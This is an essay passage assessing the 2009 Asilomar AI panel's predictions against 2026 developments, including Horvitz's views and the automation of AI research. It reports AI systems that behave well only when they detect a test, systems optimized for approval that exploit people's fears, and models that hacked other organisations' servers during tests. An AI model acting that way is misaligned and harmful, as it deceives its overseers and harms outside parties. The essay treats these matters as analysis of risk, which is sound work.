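He was less impressed by how large language models compared with human minds, saying they could not come close to the way people learn in real time and remember particular moments. Still, he admired their ability to form abstractions and expected them to keep improving. He predicted that in fifty years people would see today's technology "as a Franklin stove", the iron fireplace that Benjamin Franklin designed in the 1740s. He had said similar things about the mystery of the human mind to Mathews, and in 2016 at New York University, so GPT-4 does not seem to have changed his view on this.

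He also worried that AI might weaken people's agency. A student who asks for a whole essay, rather than for suggestions on one, gives up control of it and the thinking behind it. Horvitz wanted designers to favour uses that keep people in control, such as offering suggestions.

### AI that improves AI

On 24 February 2026 Horvitz spoke at Stanford's business school. The Stanford Daily's *Microsoft CSO calls for AI governance, foresees changes to human existence* (2026) reports that he expected AI to change the "trajectory of human existence". He compared AI to steam power and electricity, which societies took decades to absorb, and thought change would still be fast in twenty years. He was optimistic about treatments for Alzheimer's disease and ALS. An attendee contrasted the talk with the "alarmist nature" of discussion in Silicon Valley.

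When an audience member asked about safety assessments, Horvitz replied that at some point the companies that make AI models "become like electric power companies", which the newspaper took to mean that they cannot guarantee safety in every use. That is partly right, because a hospital has to check how a model performs on its own patients. But electricity behaves in the same well-understood way everywhere. If a model has learned to deceive its users, the fault probably began with the company that trained it, and a hospital may be unable to detect the problem.

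He went further in the April interview with Minor. Asked about the next five to ten years, he said that 2026 was one of the first times that people were devoting significant resources to using AI to improve AI. He said that many had treated "recursive self-improvement" as speculation or even fiction, but "we're seeing that now." He expected the resulting acceleration to bring bigger jumps than human researchers had achieved when they guided the work more closely.

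The panel reportedly had two reasons for its doubts in 2009. One was that there were no projects that might lead to self-improving systems, but by Horvitz's account such projects now exist. The other was that progress was slow and steady, which is also hard to reconcile with his description of "discontinuous leaps".

He has not endorsed Good's argument, though. In 2015 he and Dietterich took the position that machines redesigning themselves might improve a great deal without setting off a chain reaction. Big jumps in 2026 are consistent with that position, because an acceleration can level off. But he used to treat self-improvement mainly as a theoretical question, and he now treats it as something happening in laboratories.

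He told Minor that the new situation made it harder to keep AI understandable "as AI begins to build itself in complex, high dimensional spaces". In other words, AI systems may design their successors by adjusting a huge number of variables at once, in ways no person can picture. He wanted to make intelligibility "a first class goal" and keep human scientists informed about how AI works. He described his mood as "guarded optimism". He also spoke of an "asymmetry of speed", meaning that governments and other institutions change more slowly than the technology.

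### A narrowing window

Horvitz developed the point about intelligibility in *A narrowing window to understand AI*, a June 2026 article in *Science* written with Robert West of the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne (EPFL). They warned that without sustained effort, people might come to depend on systems they "can neither adequately understand nor effectively guide" (quoted in Pettersen, *When the Creation Becomes Opaque*, 2026).

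Several trends contribute to the problem, including the use of AI to design and refine other AI, which is part of the argument that Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI*. People who design a system at least know what they were trying to do. If an AI makes the design choices, people may have to work out the reasons afterwards, and by then the AI may already be building the next version.

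Pettersen says that Horvitz and West think AI systems, which are learning more about people, may come to recognize the fears, uncertainties and need for belonging behind people's preferences. A system optimized for approval could use this knowledge to remove friction, and could gradually weaken people's curiosity and scepticism. Pettersen adds that they expect AI to become more attentive to the contexts in which people evaluate it. If a system behaves well only when it detects a test, passing the test is poor evidence of how it will behave afterwards.

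The chance to understand AI could be lost for good if people lose both the ability and the desire to understand it. Tech Edition's *Microsoft warns that understanding of AI may be slipping* reports the authors' concern that people may lose interest. Later research can close an ordinary gap in knowledge, but this one would be much harder to close if the systems had become indispensable, nobody could follow how they were designed, and most users were content with the results. The authors therefore want researchers to make a sustained effort now to keep AI intelligible. They also want testing in real-world conditions, which is sensible if systems can detect when they are in a laboratory.

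One objection is that people have always relied on things they don't understand. Doctors used general anaesthetics for well over a century without knowing exactly how they worked, because trials and experience showed what the drugs did. AI differs from an anaesthetic because it can detect that it is being tested and can help to design its replacement. A better objection is that AI could explain AI, and Horvitz had told Mathews that he wanted systems to become "better explainers". That may well be the most practical approach, but people would still need an independent way to check the explanations.

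The danger Horvitz now describes is a slow loss of control, which could happen without any sudden explosion as people hand over more decisions to systems they understand less and less. It resembles the "slow, insidious course of refinement" in his 2014 memo much more than the sudden takeover that concerned him least in 2023. His growing alarm therefore does not mean that he now accepts the scenario he dismissed in 2015.

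### Reading the change

Horvitz does not appear to have said publicly whether the 2009 panel was wrong, so any change of mind has to be inferred from his other statements. He still expects great benefits, and told Minor that AI-assisted medicine could extend healthy lives by decades. He also still responds to most dangers by calling for research and early precautions. But by 2026 he was warning of a deadline, whereas he and Selman had seen no emergency in 2009.

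His job affects how much weight to give some of these views. In 2023 Microsoft was putting OpenAI's technology into its search engine, and a six-month pause on the next generation of models would have hurt its business. In the interview in which he opposed the pause, Horvitz also defended Microsoft's decision to lay off its ethics and society team. He called the team peripheral and estimated that more than 120 people had worked on the safety of the new products. But he had preferred research to restrictions long before Microsoft had a large language model to sell, so commercial interest is at most part of the explanation.

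The same job gives him unusual access. He saw GPT-4 early, and he told Minor that Microsoft and OpenAI run a joint safety board that reviews significant new models before deployment. He probably has first-hand knowledge when he says that companies are using AI to improve AI. A warning that people are losing their grasp of the technology is less convenient for Microsoft than an argument against a pause, although it also promotes the products as powerful.

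## How the panel's 2009 judgements compare with the evidence of 2026

The 2009 panel's warnings about crime and weapons have held up best. No intelligence explosion has happened, but the main reason people gave for doubting one no longer holds. Other judgements were so vague that they are hard to assess.

### Timing

The panelists reportedly estimated that human-level AI was 20 to 1,000 years away, a range that begins in July 2029. The range will prove wrong only if human-level AI arrives before then, which some forecasters now expect.

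The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its "AI 2027" scenario, updated its forecasts in November 2026 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All the contributors thought AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. If they are right, even the earliest estimate at Asilomar was too late.

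Ege Erdil, a researcher who expects a longer wait, took part in a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published that same month as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040, which is 31 years after the panel met and still close to the early end of the panel's range. He also gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. An estimate that would have put him among the panel's dissenters in 2009 makes him one of the cautious voices in 2026.

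Present AI systems do some work as well as professionals but fail at much of the rest. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2. An agent that fails at more than half of such projects is not yet as capable as a person across a wide range of tasks, but a rise of that size in thirteen months makes an estimate of several centuries very hard to defend. The shortest estimates in the 2009 range could still prove right, but progress since then has made most of the others implausible.

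### The intelligence explosion

The panel reportedly assumed that no project could lead to self-improving systems. That assumption no longer holds, and two AI companies have published figures on how much has changed.

Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. The company based the estimate on ratings by its own models, so Claude was in effect helping to grade its own work, and deciding who "led" a piece of work is partly a matter of judgement. The increase is more convincing than the exact percentage.

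OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) looks at research tasks that staff gave to AI agents and that would take a person two to four hours. It estimates that the agents finished 46% of these without help in October, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. The 46% is not AI's share of all OpenAI's research, because researchers presumably hand over tasks they think an agent has some chance of finishing, and the figure leaves out projects that take weeks.

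How much does partial automation speed up research? Suppose, generously, that AI does 26% of the work instantly and people do the other 74% at their old pace. A project that used to take 100 days now takes 74, so research goes about 1.35 times as fast:

1 ÷ (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35

The speed-up stays at a factor of 1.35, however fast the AI becomes, until AI takes over more of the work. If AI did 90% of the work, the limit would be 10, and there would be no limit only if AI did all of it. This calculation is crude because people can rearrange a project to rely more on the work that AI does quickly. Still, it shows why AI can do a quarter of a laboratory's research without causing anything that looks like an intelligence explosion.

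Good's chain reaction also requires each improvement to lead to another at least as large. If AI gets 10% better and the improved AI then finds a further 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, the total gain levels off at a little over 20%. If the first 10% leads to 12%, and that to a still larger gain, the improvements keep growing. Nobody has shown which case applies to real AI research. Ideas may get harder to find, and experiments need computing power and time, however clever the researcher. But the AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts mainly because it estimated that AI was already speeding up one laboratory's research.

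The panel doubted an intelligence explosion because nobody was trying to produce one. That reason no longer holds, but it is still undecided whether the panel's conclusion was right. Anyone who doubts an explosion in 2026 needs an argument about diminishing returns, such as the one from computational complexity that Dietterich and Horvitz sketched in 2015. The panelists who asked in 2009 for a better definition of "intelligence explosion" look prescient, because the dispute now depends on how much each round of improvement contributes to the next.

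### Loss of control

The panel doubted that there would be a "large-scale loss of control", and none has occurred. The International AI Safety Report 2026, published in February, was written by more than a hundred experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It concluded that current systems lacked the abilities to cause an irretrievable loss of human control, but were improving at relevant ones, such as working for long periods on their own. It also found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, which makes dangerous abilities easier to miss. Experts still disagreed widely about how likely the worst outcomes were.

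A run of smaller incidents followed. ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) reports that OpenAI revealed in July that a combination of its models had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI start-up. The models included the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable system still in internal testing. Days later, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had hacked into three other organisations during tests. Meta reported a similar case in early August.

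The public argument flared up in September. Two former Anthropic safety researchers said that existential threats from AI were getting too little attention. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the industry needed to slow down. He warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards. Unlike almost everything the 2009 panel wrote, this warning has a date on it, and by September 2027 people will be able to see whether it was too pessimistic. (If companies do add the safeguards, of course, a quiet year would prove little.)

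Some observers pointed out that people had disabled some of the guardrails in the July incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic, so sceptics can reasonably say that the behaviour is weaker evidence about the products the public uses. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued more broadly that AI will spread through society slowly, as electricity did, and that people can keep control by familiar means such as audits, monitoring and fail-safes. They think people can use AI safely without first solving the problem of a superintelligence that resists its makers.

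The point about guardrails is valid, but engineers learn what happens when guardrails fail by testing models without them. In this test, models attacked outsiders whom nobody had asked them to attack. Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right that ordinary precautions can prevent a great deal. Their argument is weaker if AI development speeds itself up, because audits and institutions need time to work.

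None of the incidents was a full loss of control, since people could evidently still find out what had happened and correct it. The incidents therefore don't refute the panel's doubt, though it has less support than in 2009. Horvitz and Selman also recorded a less famous request for research to prevent surprises from complex systems, and that request has held up much better. An AI system breaking into another company's servers during a test is a clear example of such a surprise.

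### The near-term warnings

In 2009 the co-chairs knew of no criminal or hostile uses of AI, but they named "hostile governments" among the possible culprits. In 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers had used its AI in a cyberattack on about 30 companies and government agencies around the world, and that the hackers very probably belonged to a group backed by the Chinese state. This evidence comes from Anthropic itself, but a company has little reason to invent a story about the misuse of its own product.

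The hackers of 2025 used a commercial AI system rather than the self-directed malware the panel had pictured. The system ran on its maker's computers, so the maker could watch for misuse and cut off the hackers' access. The panel did not discuss this advantage for defenders, which disappears when attackers run a model on their own machines. The panel was right on the main point, that people should prepare before the first attack.

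The panel's interim report considers machines that express feelings they don't have, which was a good guess about today's chatbots, but not machines that impersonate a real person by copying their face or voice. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists the end of trust in photographs and recordings, which the panel did not predict in print, among the main developments of the past five years.

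The panel thought machines "might one-day" make or advise on high-stakes decisions, including the targeting of weapons. In September 2026, CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military* reported Anthropic's finding that an adversary linked to Iran had used Claude to try to target American naval forces. The panel's wording covered this case, in which people sought and may have received AI's advice, as well as weapons that choose their own targets. The panel also asked whether existing law could cope, and that question is still open. Smith notes that AI governance is fragmented and that countries agree on little about its direction.

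The panel also wanted machines that could explain themselves. Its warning was sound, but the research it hoped for has fallen behind. A chatbot will explain its answer when asked, but the explanation may not match the computation that produced the answer. *Introducing the 2026 AI Index Report*, published in April 2026 by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), describes the systems needed to govern, evaluate and understand AI as "falling dangerously behind". Horvitz and West made a similar complaint in *Science* two months later.

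The co-chairs also correctly noted in the interim report that toolkits were about to bring sophisticated methods to developers well outside the research community. They mentioned it in passing, in a list of reasons why the subject mattered even though progress was slow. The spread of AI to non-experts turned out to be one of the largest changes of the following years.

### The third AI100 report

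On 10 November 2026, the project that grew out of the 2009 Asilomar panel published an assessment of the state of AI, *AI Goes Mainstream: The Scaling Era and the Rise of Generative AI*. Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford chaired the twelve-person Study Panel. Sheila McIlraith of the University of Toronto, who chairs the Standing Committee that commissioned it, was a member of the 2009 panel.

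The Study Panel describes risk very differently from its predecessors. According to Smith, one of its twelve main conclusions is that "AI risks once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging". As recently as 2018, Grosz and Stone had used "science fiction" to dismiss general-purpose AI. The Study Panel no longer treats that label as a reason to ignore a risk, though its wording does not endorse Good's intelligence explosion and it found no consensus on artificial general intelligence. It also concludes that military AI has gone from speculation to "a transformative force in active conflicts", and that powerful AI systems might themselves cause real harm in cybersecurity.

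The Stanford AI100 panel credits most of the progress since 2021 to scaling, which means building systems with ever more data and computing power. It expects scaling to reach limits because new, high-quality data is scarce and computing for the most advanced models costs too much (Constantin 2026, *Stanford AI100 report*). The panel expects developers to turn to smarter algorithms, smaller models and giving models more time to reason about each question.

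This forecast calls for some caution, because AI100's previous panel also thought, in 2021, that general methods such as deep learning were running into limits, just before those methods produced ChatGPT. The 2026 claim is more specific, and the shortage of data may well be real. But letting a model reason for longer is another way to use computing power to get better answers, so the end of one kind of scaling need not slow AI down. The Study Panel seems to accept this. Constantin quotes its warning that "This report will be out of date by the time you read it," and the panel expects the next five years to be as surprising as the last five if the pace holds.

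The 2009 panel expected AI to do great good in healthcare, education, commerce and scientific discovery. The Study Panel finds the clearest support for this in science, and cites the 2024 Nobel Prizes in Physics and Chemistry. The benefit to commerce is more doubtful. The Study Panel writes that "AI is not yet paying its way", because the gains do not show in macroeconomic data or companies' returns, even though investment in data centres and chips has surpassed earlier booms.

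The report also covers the gradual route to losing control. Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026), the page for a talk that Wooldridge gave on 18 November, links to a Financial Times article on the dangers of AI "handoverism". According to the page's summary, the Study Panel sees AI deployment as a collective choice, not something technology makes inevitable. The gradual route in Horvitz's 2014 memo rests on a similar idea, since people who hand over decisions a few at a time may never notice that they are making a choice.

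### Judging by hindsight

The 2009 panel could not have known about large language models. Selman later took the unforeseen success of deep learning as support for the roboticist Hans Moravec's older "hardware hypothesis", which held that machine intelligence mainly required enough computing power. The idea was already available when the panel met at Asilomar, but there was not yet good evidence for it.

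Even the enthusiasts of 2009 misjudged how AI would advance. *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) reported the survey from the 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence. Its respondents may prove better forecasters of timing than the panel, but they underestimated what money could achieve. AI Impacts records that their dates moved by only a few years when the survey asked them to imagine 100 billion dollars of funding. A strong majority also expected more from designs that integrate many methods than from any narrow technical approach. Companies instead put vast sums into scaling up one family of methods.

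AI100's 2021 panel also underestimated how far scaling would go. In his November talk, Wooldridge revisited its predictions and asked why the field's own insiders had made this mistake. Those insiders had already seen GPT-3, whereas the 2009 panelists had almost no evidence of what scaling could do, so the earlier panel can hardly be faulted for underestimating it.

But the panel did not need to foresee the technology to take the risk seriously, because the argument that machines might escape human control was much older than any of the systems in dispute. ABC News traces it to Alan Turing, who predicted in 1951 that machines would eventually take control, and to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned less than a decade later that people might be unable to stop them. McAllester, a member of the panel, already expected a chain reaction eventually.

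The panel advised telling the public about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes". Its interim report gave no figure and no period, so a reader could not tell whether "low" meant one in ten or one in a million, over ten years or a thousand. Horvitz's 2011 case for studying improbable catastrophes also implies that a low likelihood is not in itself a reason for comfort.

The panel's advice has a decent defence. In 2009 films and popular books dominated public discussion of AI, and nobody could identify a concrete danger. Alarm might have held back useful research while doing very little for safety. The panel also asked for more work on the problem as well as offering reassurance, which is roughly how a careful scientist should respond to an unlikely but serious risk.

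That defence justifies the panel's scepticism better than its confidence. Researchers have since become much less comfortable. In a large survey of AI researchers, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart found that between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording of the question, saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. Respondents broadly agreed that research on reducing AI's risks deserved higher priority. These researchers may be as wrong as their predecessors, but "low likelihood" no longer fairly describes what the field believes.

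The panel could have given the public a more accurate message with what it knew at the time. It could have said that its members were on the whole sceptical, that their estimates of how long human-level AI would take differed by a factor of fifty, and that hardly anyone had yet studied what would happen afterwards.
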